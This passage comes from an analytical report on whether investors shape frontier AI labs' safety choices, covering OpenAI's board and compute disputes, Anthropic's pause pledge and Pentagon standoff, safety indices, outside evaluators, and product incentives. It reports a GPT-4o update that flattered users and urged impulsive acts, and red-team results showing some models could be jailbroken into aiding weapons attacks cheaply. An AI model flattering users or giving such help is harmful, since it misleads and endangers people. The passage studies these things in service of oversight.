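Microsoft's influence is clearest in the choice of new directors. On 21 November Altman exchanged texts about candidates with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*, which draws on an unredacted copy of the texts, reports that Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella testified that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

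Microsoft did not always get its way. Smith thought the economist Larry Summers was "too risky", but Summers became a director anyway. Nadella also pointed out that Altman had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Even so, the largest investor was helping to choose the people who would supervise the lab's safety. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem and that he wanted directors mature enough to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

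Microsoft's formal veto became more important in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, and a funding round led by SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year. Microsoft had a lot at stake, since its board had received a projection in January 2023 of a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire's report of Nadella's testimony. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). If he was right, OpenAI could not continue that work without accepting investors' terms.

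### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI much more capable than people. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the compute the company had "secured to date".

By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had broken up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same month, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, Fortune reported that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

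The promise of 20% was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units and the company's supply then doubled every year, the team's 20 units would be only 2.5% of the 800 units available after three years. OpenAI also didn't say how quickly it would hand over the compute, so it could have claimed for years that it still intended to keep the promise.

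No known document shows Microsoft or any other investor asking OpenAI to withhold the chips. OpenAI was short of compute, and any chip the team used could not serve customers or train the next model. Microsoft, then its only cloud provider, was also short, and Nadella testified that it could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. Investors had an indirect part, because revenue and better models would help OpenAI raise its next round, while the team's research might produce nothing to sell for years.

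Office politics may explain as much as money does. Sutskever had tried and failed to remove the chief executive, which probably made it harder for his team to compete for chips. When Musk's lawyer asked why he left, he said that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, and did not mention compute.

Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until the company disbanded it in 2024. She testified that efforts to bring products to market had compromised OpenAI's commitment to safety, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her testimony supports Leike's complaint but does not show whether the commercial pressure came from investors, competitors or OpenAI's managers.

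### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic promised in 2023 that it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. It removed that commitment on 24 February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic now promises to report regularly on the risks of its models and to publish a list of safety goals. It would consider a delay mainly if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

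Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that a unilateral pause made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. There is no public record of an investor asking for the change. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, so it did not urgently need money either.

The policy's history also supports Kaplan's explanation. From October 2024 it had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, so the company was already worried about stopping while others carried on.

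Investors could still have influenced the decision without asking for anything. Anthropic was widely expected to sell shares to the public, and a binding promise to stop work would have been awkward to explain in a prospectus. In the prospectus, published in October, Anthropic warned that it would lose to its rivals without AI that helps build better AI. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. That position suits shareholders, but a lab with no shareholders could also hold it if it believed its rivals were less careful.

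The argument that pausing alone is pointless is also weaker than Anthropic suggests. In Gan's racing model, a lab that slows down alone still reduces the risk somewhat. Giving up that reduction is a real loss, though it may be reasonable if the lab would otherwise lose its influence over the industry.

Some of the people who most wanted Anthropic to be careful later turned against it. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety in September 2026 and joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Former employees also told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Anthropic replied that it still wanted a "race to the top", in which labs compete to be safe.

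### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already supplying the US military with AI for classified work when the military demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to cooperate, or to label it a "supply-chain risk", which could stop military suppliers from using its products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still refused, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

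On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation. The two sides were still negotiating. A Pentagon official was on the phone at that moment, suggesting that Anthropic accept the analysis of some bulk data on Americans, according to a source cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of its annual revenue. The designation threatened much more, because most of the company's revenue came from businesses, many of which also sold to the government. Hegseth claimed that every government contractor would have to stop using Anthropic's products in any part of its business, though Anthropic said he had no power to require this.

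The backers reacted in different ways.

| Backer | In public | In private, according to reports |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Kept offering Claude to customers for work outside defence; belonged to a trade group that wrote to Hegseth | Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side in a meeting with Hegseth, and discussed the dispute with Amodei |
| Microsoft | Kept offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon; filed a court brief supporting Anthropic | Little known |
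| Google | Kept offering Claude for work outside defence | Little known |
| Nvidia | Belonged to the same trade group; its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he hoped for an agreement but that failure would not be the end of the world | Little known |
| Lightspeed and Iconiq (venture funds) | Silent in the first days | Contacted Anthropic's executives and looked for a solution with other investors |

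The trade group's letter cautiously supported Anthropic. It expressed concern about the use of the designation in a contract dispute, but Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) noted that the letter did not name the company. OpenAI also belonged to the group and had just signed its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Amazon's business interests could explain Jassy's reluctance even if he didn't oppose Anthropic's limits. The company sells cloud services to the government and had little to gain from a public quarrel with it. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that one investor feared speaking up would inflame the administration, and that another said Anthropic had asked for silence. A backer's silence is therefore weak evidence of its views.

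Seven people told Reuters that investors had privately pressed Anthropic to settle the dispute while repeating their support for the company. Some investors contacted people they knew in the Trump administration. Others were annoyed that Amodei had antagonised officials instead of cultivating them, and one person familiar with the talks called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

These investors mainly wanted to avoid a ban covering all of the Pentagon's contractors, and the reports do not show them demanding that Anthropic abandon its limits. Some thought Amodei could no longer give in, because he would alienate employees and the customers who had come to Claude because of his stance.

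Smaller investors were openly divided. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) draws on interviews with six of Anthropic's investors. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the company's limits but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same abilities with fewer constraints. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the business, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. Anthropic had about 270 investors, so six interviews cannot show what most of them believed.

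Anthropic soon tried again to reach a deal. *Anthropic seeks to renegotiate its AI deal with US DoD, says report* suggests that conversations with investors prompted this, but this is uncertain because Anthropic had been negotiating right up to the ban, before most of the reported conversations, and had its own reasons to want the designation lifted.

Anthropic also went to court, and in August a federal district court largely ruled in its favour, finding that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the designation, according to Nolan, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company still had not accepted the Pentagon's terms when it published its prospectus in October, in which it told future shareholders that the dispute might harm its reputation whoever won.

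Amodei's convictions are the simplest explanation for the refusal. He knew about the threatened designation before he refused, and couldn't have known that Claude would become the country's most downloaded app. But refusing was easier for Anthropic than it would have been for a lab that needed money or depended on government contracts. The refusal also did little to limit what the military could do with AI, because OpenAI made its own agreement with the military the same day. OpenAI said that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons too, and that it was trying to get Anthropic's designation removed.

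### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals with access to the model could have used such flaws to break into computers before anyone fixed them. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

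Of the eleven outside partners named at the launch, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia owned shares in Anthropic, and Broadcom supplied its chips. The other six were Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 more organisations that maintain important software also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

Anthropic's backers gained an advantage because they could study and use a powerful model that most of their competitors could not buy. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run much of the world's computing, so a list based only on which companies' software most needed protection would have included them. Apple and the Linux Foundation, which are not known to be investors, also got access, which suggests that owning shares was not a requirement. Outsiders would need to know which applicants Anthropic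 turned down to tell whether shareholders received special treatment.

No report shows that investors asked for the restriction or opposed it. Anthropic must have lost some sales because of it, but perhaps not many, since the company was already short of computing capacity and Mythos Preview was expensive to run. Announcing that it had a model too powerful to sell was also good advertising. But the danger Anthropic described was specific, and the partners could check it by looking at the flaws in their own software. Safety is therefore a more credible reason for this restriction than for a delay that a lab justifies only with unpublished tests.

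### Where the pressure came from

| Decision | What backers are known to have wanted | Most likely main pressure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's independence | Google wanted to keep control | Ownership |
| OpenAI's revenue target | $100 million of revenue, by Altman's account | The next funding round |
| Altman's return | Microsoft wanted stability, and to keep staff away from competitors | Staff, with Microsoft's offer behind them |
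| Compute for Superalignment | Nothing recorded | Scarce compute and demand for products |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Nothing recorded | Competitors |
| Anthropic's military limits | Many investors wanted a settlement | Government on one side, staff and customers on the other |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Nothing recorded | The model's dangers, and perhaps scarce compute |

Backers gave their clearest instructions about control of the labs. Google refused to make DeepMind independent, and Microsoft commented on directors and negotiated over OpenAI's structure. These records contain no order from an investor to shorten a safety test or release a dangerous model. Investors may not need to give such orders if they can influence who runs a lab and how much it must earn.

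The need for money had its strongest effect at OpenAI in 2022, when the company was waiting for its largest investment up to then. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion when it resisted the Pentagon. This fits the idea that a lab with plenty of cash is freer to disappoint its backers, though the labs also had different leaders and faced different demands. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in the same month, so having money did not make it more cautious in general or protect it from competitors.

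Staff were the most powerful group in both public crises, but they pushed in opposite directions. At OpenAI, they overturned a decision by the board meant to oversee safety. At Anthropic, investors believed that staff would not forgive the company for backing down. Employees at both companies held shares in their employer, so financial interests alone cannot explain the difference. Anthropic had recruited many people who cared about AI's dangers, while OpenAI's employees were defending a chief executive they trusted against directors most of them hardly knew.

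### What the records leave out

Musk's lawyers chose which documents to file, and they wanted to show that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. Messages in which Microsoft supported a delay or asked for more tests would not have helped them. The witnesses also had interests. Nadella was defending his company against a claim of up to $134 billion. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Musk owns a competing lab.

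The lawsuit also makes Microsoft look more intrusive than other investors, because it made Nadella's texts to Altman public. No court has published Jassy's messages to Amodei or the discussions between Google's managers and DeepMind. Amazon may have interfered less than Microsoft, or it may only have avoided a lawsuit. Reports on the Pentagon dispute rely heavily on anonymous investors, who had reason to present themselves as sensible peacemakers.

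Decisions that nobody contested are even harder to study. Suppose a manager thinks a new model needs three months of testing but asks for only one because she expects investors to be unhappy. If everyone agrees to the plan, there is no memo, resignation or angry text for a court to publish later. An investor's request for more caution can also go unrecorded if the lab quietly agrees to it. Famous disputes show how backers behave when a lab resists them, but much of their influence may be on what people at the lab choose not to propose.

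## Comparisons between labs: whether funding goes with safety practice

Comparing labs might still reveal quiet pressure from investors. If one kind of backer makes a lab less careful, labs with that kind of backer should have weaker safety practice than other labs.

### Grades and sources of money

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades nine companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies from F (0) to A+ (4.3) in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades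 within each area, then across all six.

| Company | Main source of money | Grade | Score | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cloud providers and venture funds, joined by public shareholders in November 2026 | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Strategic investors | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company (Alphabet) | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | Its own advertising business | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
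| Z.ai (China) | Public shareholders | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Parent company (Alibaba) | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | Elon Musk's companies | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | Its founder's hedge fund | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral (France) | Venture funds and strategic investors | F | 0.33 | No |

A lab's source of funding is a poor predictor of its grade. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all depended on outside investors, and they came first, second and last. xAI and DeepSeek, which get their money from their founders' other businesses, both finished in the bottom three, which is the closest thing to a pattern. But even if funding had no effect on grades, any two given labs would have a 1 in 12 chance of both finishing in the bottom three.

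Ownership also affects the grades directly, because one indicator measures whether a company's legal structure puts safety above profit. A lab with an unusual charter can therefore gain marks regardless of how it tests its models. Anthropic's best grades were for information sharing (B+) and governance (B). If those two areas are left out, its lead over OpenAI, calculated from the letter grades, falls from 0.45 to about 0.28 of a point, but the top three stay in the same order.

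### Why the grades reward disclosure

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places. If answering were unrelated to the grades, the chance of this split would be 1 in 126. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and it gives the experts more evidence to read. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it sent no answers. Careful labs may also be more willing to answer questions, so the split does not show that the grades measure disclosure alone. But the institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it must assume companies' official reports are true.

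Scores for voluntary commitments have the same weakness. The index checks, for example, whether a company signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and whether it reported on its safety work to the G7 countries. A lab can do both without changing how it tests a model. Anthropic's public list of how it meets its own commitments, last updated in July 2026, mostly names policies, testing programmes and memberships. Outsiders can confirm that many of these exist without knowing how well they work.

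A published safety document can also be wrong. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the risk from its models as very low. The company later raised this to low because the report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but said it now considered other undiscovered problems more likely. A lab that never looked for such a gap could have kept its rating of very low.

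The nonprofit FAR.AI compared labs by attacking their models instead of reading their documents. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much it would cost an attacker to make each of four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be made to help for less than $300. Yet the index's experts had given Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI, so a lab can evidently assess dangers fairly well and still sell a model with weak safeguards.

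The two models that held up came from labs with outside investors, and the two that failed came from labs inside larger companies. That fits the idea that labs that must keep raising money have more reason to protect their reputations. But with only four models, chance alone would produce the same split one time in six.

### What nine labs can show

Even a strong link between funding and grades could have several explanations. Backers choose labs as well as influence them, and some of Anthropic's investors praised its attention to safety when they bought shares. With only nine companies, researchers also cannot separate the effect of funding from the effects of the labs' many other differences.

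Changes that several labs made at about the same time are more informative than the labs' ranks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, even if other labs did not, when their models came close to agreed danger limits. DeepMind has a rich parent company and Meta has its own profits, while Anthropic and OpenAI had to raise money from investors. Competition among the four explains the weaker pledges better than any one kind of funding does.

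Researchers could also study a lab whose funding changes while its leaders stay the same. Anthropic's listing is such a case, and they could compare the change in its grades over the next few years with the change in OpenAI's. But a listed company has to publish more, which could raise Anthropic's grade even if its safety practice stayed the same. The repeated attack tests would be a better measure, because publishing more does not make a model harder to misuse.

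### How much compute and staff safety gets

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave an unusually direct measure of its safety work, estimating that safety took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development. The figure covers a single week, from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If that week was typical, safety would account for roughly $580 million of the $9.7 billion Anthropic spent on research computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year.

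The figure is approximate because Anthropic sorted the work using best-effort labels. It also understates the effort that goes into safety. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, according to ITHome's *Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D* (2026, in Chinese). A large team could spend months studying a model's mistakes while using few chips.

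Estimates for OpenAI do not separate safety from other research. Gan cites figures that put research and development at about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. The 20% that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team does not show what it actually spent.

Safety staff numbers are also hard to compare, because an engineer who builds a filter against misuse might belong to the safety team at one lab and the product team at another. The clearest difference is at the bottom of the table, where the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

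### Where more safety compute could come from

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. A lab that moved from 6% towards a third would have to take chips from serving customers or from research that makes its models more capable. Gan's allocation model addresses which of these two uses should be cut.

The model starts with a lab that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The timetable and the danger are those of Gan's racing model: 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A regulator can change the split to reduce the danger, but must limit both the services customers lose and the delay to each advance, which may not exceed 12 months. Safety research builds up knowledge at a speed of

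½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

where s is safety's share of compute and a speed of 1 is the speed at the starting share. The first half stands for learning that needs no extra chips, such as studying models already in use. Doubling the share to 10% raises the speed to only 1.21, and quadrupling it to 20% raises it to 1.5.

Suppose the regulator moves one percentage point of compute to safety. If it comes from customers, they get less service now, but research stays on schedule. If it comes from capability research, that research finishes about three days later. Safety knowledge then has longer to grow before each new ability arrives, which in the main example removes 25% more danger than taking the compute from customers. But customers must wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will free up when it finishes.

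The main result is that the source of safety compute with the smaller loss of service depends on how much customers gain when capability research finishes. If they will then receive more than 63.5% of all compute, a delay would hurt them a lot, so the safety compute should come from their current share. If they will receive less, capability research should slow down as well. Timing matters almost as much as the source, because safety knowledge gained early reduces all later risk. A constant safety share of 14.8%, taken from customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 58%. To reach 51% with the same loss of service, the lab must start with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduce the share later.

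The 63.5% threshold rises when capability research already uses a large share of compute, because each percentage point taken from research then causes less delay. This is why Gan advises Anthropic, based on its 2026 accounts, to slow research before limiting customers' use. The advice might have been different a year earlier. The 2025 accounts showed only that at least 62% of compute spending went to uses other than paying customers, below the 64% at which the advice changes. Even the 2026 advice is uncertain, because the accounts group free users and internal use with research.

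Gan assumes that the danger ends when the research ends, that the lab has no aims of its own, and that rivals matter only through the 12-month limit. The model therefore describes what a regulator should want and cannot be used to predict how a lab with impatient shareholders would behave. But Gan infers from Anthropic's prospectus that the company sells less computing than its customers would buy, to keep chips for research. Its backers have evidently accepted lower sales now, but for stronger models as much as for safety.

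Any rule about compute shares would need better records. Anthropic plans its computing as one pool instead of counting each job separately. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs log the chips, model and data used in every job, then publish how much compute went to making models more capable. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if a lab tried to cheat. That error could be as large as Anthropic's entire reported safety share, so the audits would detect a big slowdown in research better than a small increase in safety work.

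### Evaluators inside the labs

Six people from METR have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced in October 2026. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. Labs give it access to their models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Although a lab that disliked METR's findings could not cut its salaries, it could make much of its work impossible by withdrawing the access and tokens.

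Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. This is a plausible safety reason, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead. METR had the right to tell readers when its findings depended on the missing evidence.

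OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November. Each evaluator works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Four evaluators with different methods may notice more than a single evaluator would, but agreeing the scope in advance lets a lab exclude subjects it doesn't want examined. Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives wider access but depends more on one organisation's judgment. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

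METR's report on Anthropic appeared on 5 November, two weeks before the company's shares began trading, and OpenAI announced its agreements in the same month. This timing invites suspicion, because a lab about to sell shares has reason to look trustworthy. But such a lab also has reason to avoid surprises. A damaging report that lowered the offer price by 1% would have cost the sellers about $800 million, though investors may have welcomed the faster progress that METR found. METR had also begun its work in mid-August, before Dario Amodei publicly called for a slower pace. The dates are consistent with both a marketing plan and a real wish for scrutiny. If Anthropic keeps the evaluators, and their right to publish, now that it has sold the shares, that will be better evidence of such a wish.

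### Whether safety groups can criticise freely

METR has criticised Anthropic in public without losing its access. In May 2026 it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, METR found, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. This is only one case, and METR's approval is valuable because people believe METR is independent. A less well-known group might have more to lose by criticising a lab.

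Donors create a less visible dependence. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were among Anthropic's early investors and are also major donors to AI safety work. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which gives Anthropic its highest grade, a C+. However, outside experts set the grades, and a C+ is only modest praise. Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the institute, later signed the November statement against Anthropic, so the connection evidently did not stop him from criticizing the company.

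Such ties will probably grow. At the offer price, the shares that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away were worth about $110 billion. If 1% of that went to AI safety groups, they would receive more than $1 billion. A group that hopes for a grant may soften its criticism even if the founders ask for nothing in return. If the donors hold their gifts in Anthropic shares, the money available for safety work would also rise and fall with the share price.

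Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, reported that some groups feared losing funds if they signed the statement against Anthropic. His organisation wrote to potential signatories, so he was well placed to hear such fears, but he also had an interest in explaining why some groups did not sign. Others may have declined because they disagreed with the statement or wanted to keep working with Anthropic. Fear of losing money does not show that a donor threatened anyone. Grant records could help settle the matter if they showed that signatories later lost support more often than similar groups that did not sign.

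Pooling the money offers researchers some protection, because those paid from a shared fund have less to fear from any single lab. Felstead describes one such fund, for independent safety research, run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. But the members include the labs' largest backers as well as the labs, and all of them could object to research that found the whole industry was moving too fast.

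## Products in use: what the incentives did for users

Frontier labs offer much the same models to banks, individual subscribers and people who pay nothing, but they earn money from each group differently. A lab's backers lose most from failures that whoever provides the revenue would notice, and which failures those are depends on the product.

| Source of revenue | Who pays | What the payer notices | Who bears the harms the payer may miss |
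|---|---|---|---|
| Business contracts | Companies | Leaked data, wrong answers, outages, refusals | The company's own customers and staff, and the public |
| Consumer subscriptions | The user | Refusals, usage limits, an irritating tone | The user, if the harm feels pleasant, and people close to them |
| Advertising | Advertisers | Few sales, ads beside offensive text | Users of free and cheap plans |
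| Companion chatbots | Subscribers and advertisers | Dull or interrupted conversations | Children and other vulnerable users, and their families |

### Business contracts

Businesses get the best privacy terms. Since March 2023, OpenAI has trained its models on data sent through its API only if the business agrees, while individual ChatGPT users have to opt out of training. Anthropic treated individuals more like businesses until August 2025. It then asked them whether it could train on their chats, with consent selected by default, and said it would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years instead of 30 days. It did not change its terms for businesses.

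Bargaining power explains the difference better than the lab's safety reputation, because companies and individual subscribers were dealing with the same lab. A company's lawyers read the terms, and one large contract can be worth more than thousands of subscriptions.

A copyright lawsuit revealed a similar gap at OpenAI. In May 2025 a US court ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because the *New York Times* wanted them as evidence. OpenAI objected, and the obligation ended in September. The order did not affect the Enterprise plan or businesses whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data.

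Labs also scan conversations for misuse, which mainly protects people who are not customers. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, were using its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. It closed their accounts and warned the targets. Few paying customers would have noticed if Anthropic had not scanned for misuse. Its investors may still have gained, because Anthropic published the story two months later, showing officials and cautious companies that it was vigilant.

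Monitoring reduces users' privacy. Anthropic's 2025 terms allowed it to keep a conversation for up to two years if its systems had flagged it. Large customers can sometimes negotiate an exemption from storage, but individuals cannot. Yet people in Zou's experiment placed a value of about $11 a month on a promise that no human would read their chats.

Filters against dangerous requests use extra computing and block some harmless questions. In January 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported testing filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, but the filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and used 23.7% more computing. A year later, Anthropic had reduced the extra refusals to about 0.05% and the extra computing to about 1%.

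The earlier filters would have cost Anthropic about $570 million if applied to everything it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and the later ones would have cost $24 million. Paying customers complain about refusals and the lab pays for the computing, so both had good reason to want the filters improved. Outsiders benefit from the filters but would have no way of knowing if a lab weakened them.

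### Subscriptions and the flattering update

Individual users quickly notice a refusal, but they may enjoy a model that is bad for them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

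OpenAI trains each update partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited flattery.

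A modest change in weights can reverse what a model learns. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.8. If the ratings make up a quarter of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.625 to 0.575. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.62 to 0.58.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it that could stop a release. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It later called that decision wrong.

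Investors did not have to ask for this, because user approval and frequent use help sales, and investors look at similar figures when they value a company. A lab that follows those measures closely may therefore please its investors without thinking about them. However, the account of what happened comes from OpenAI, and outsiders have no separate record of the discussion. An honest misreading of test results makes the company look better than a rush to increase usage would.

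OpenAI repaired the fault quickly. The release began on a Thursday. Users shared examples of the model's absurd praise over the weekend, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Even so, a great many people had used the faulty version, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million a week. Willison (2025), in a blog post on the episode, had found that first statement "relatively thin" but welcomed the fuller account of 2 May, in which OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

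Users do not always push a lab towards safer behaviour. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many subscribers protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the older model for paying users within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and advertising lets OpenAI earn money from them. In May 2024 Altman had called ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", as Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, recalls. OpenAI began testing them in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out these limits:

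- Only adults on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan see ads.
- OpenAI labels each ad, places it apart from the answer and promises that ads do not influence answers.
- Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, and never see conversations.
- Ads may not appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics.

Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day. OpenAI also tries to predict which users are under 18 so it can avoid showing them ads.

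EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that ChatGPT uses separate systems to choose ads and write answers. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries, and a language model then picks candidates from the results. Separating the systems makes it harder for an advertiser to affect a particular answer. But OpenAI could still train the answering model in ways that favour advertisers, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* objects that users cannot check.

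The evidence so far suggests that OpenAI has kept ads out of ChatGPT's answers. Deda's employer, SE Ranking, sells search-marketing tools. On 23 July 2026, it put 50,006 shopping-related questions to ChatGPT. About 26% of the answers came with an ad, always below the text. Only 3.63% of the answers with ads cited the advertiser's website, so advertisers could have bought citations in at most that share. Most of these citations probably had nothing to do with payment, since a large travel site will often appear in an answer about hotels anyway.

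Citations are only one way to favour an advertiser. A model could also leave out a cheaper competitor or soften a criticism, and SE Ranking did not check for either. A better test would be to ask the same questions from two matched sets of accounts, one with ads and one without, and compare how often and how favourably the answers mention each advertiser. OpenAI reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but people can trust a biased answer if they don't notice the bias.

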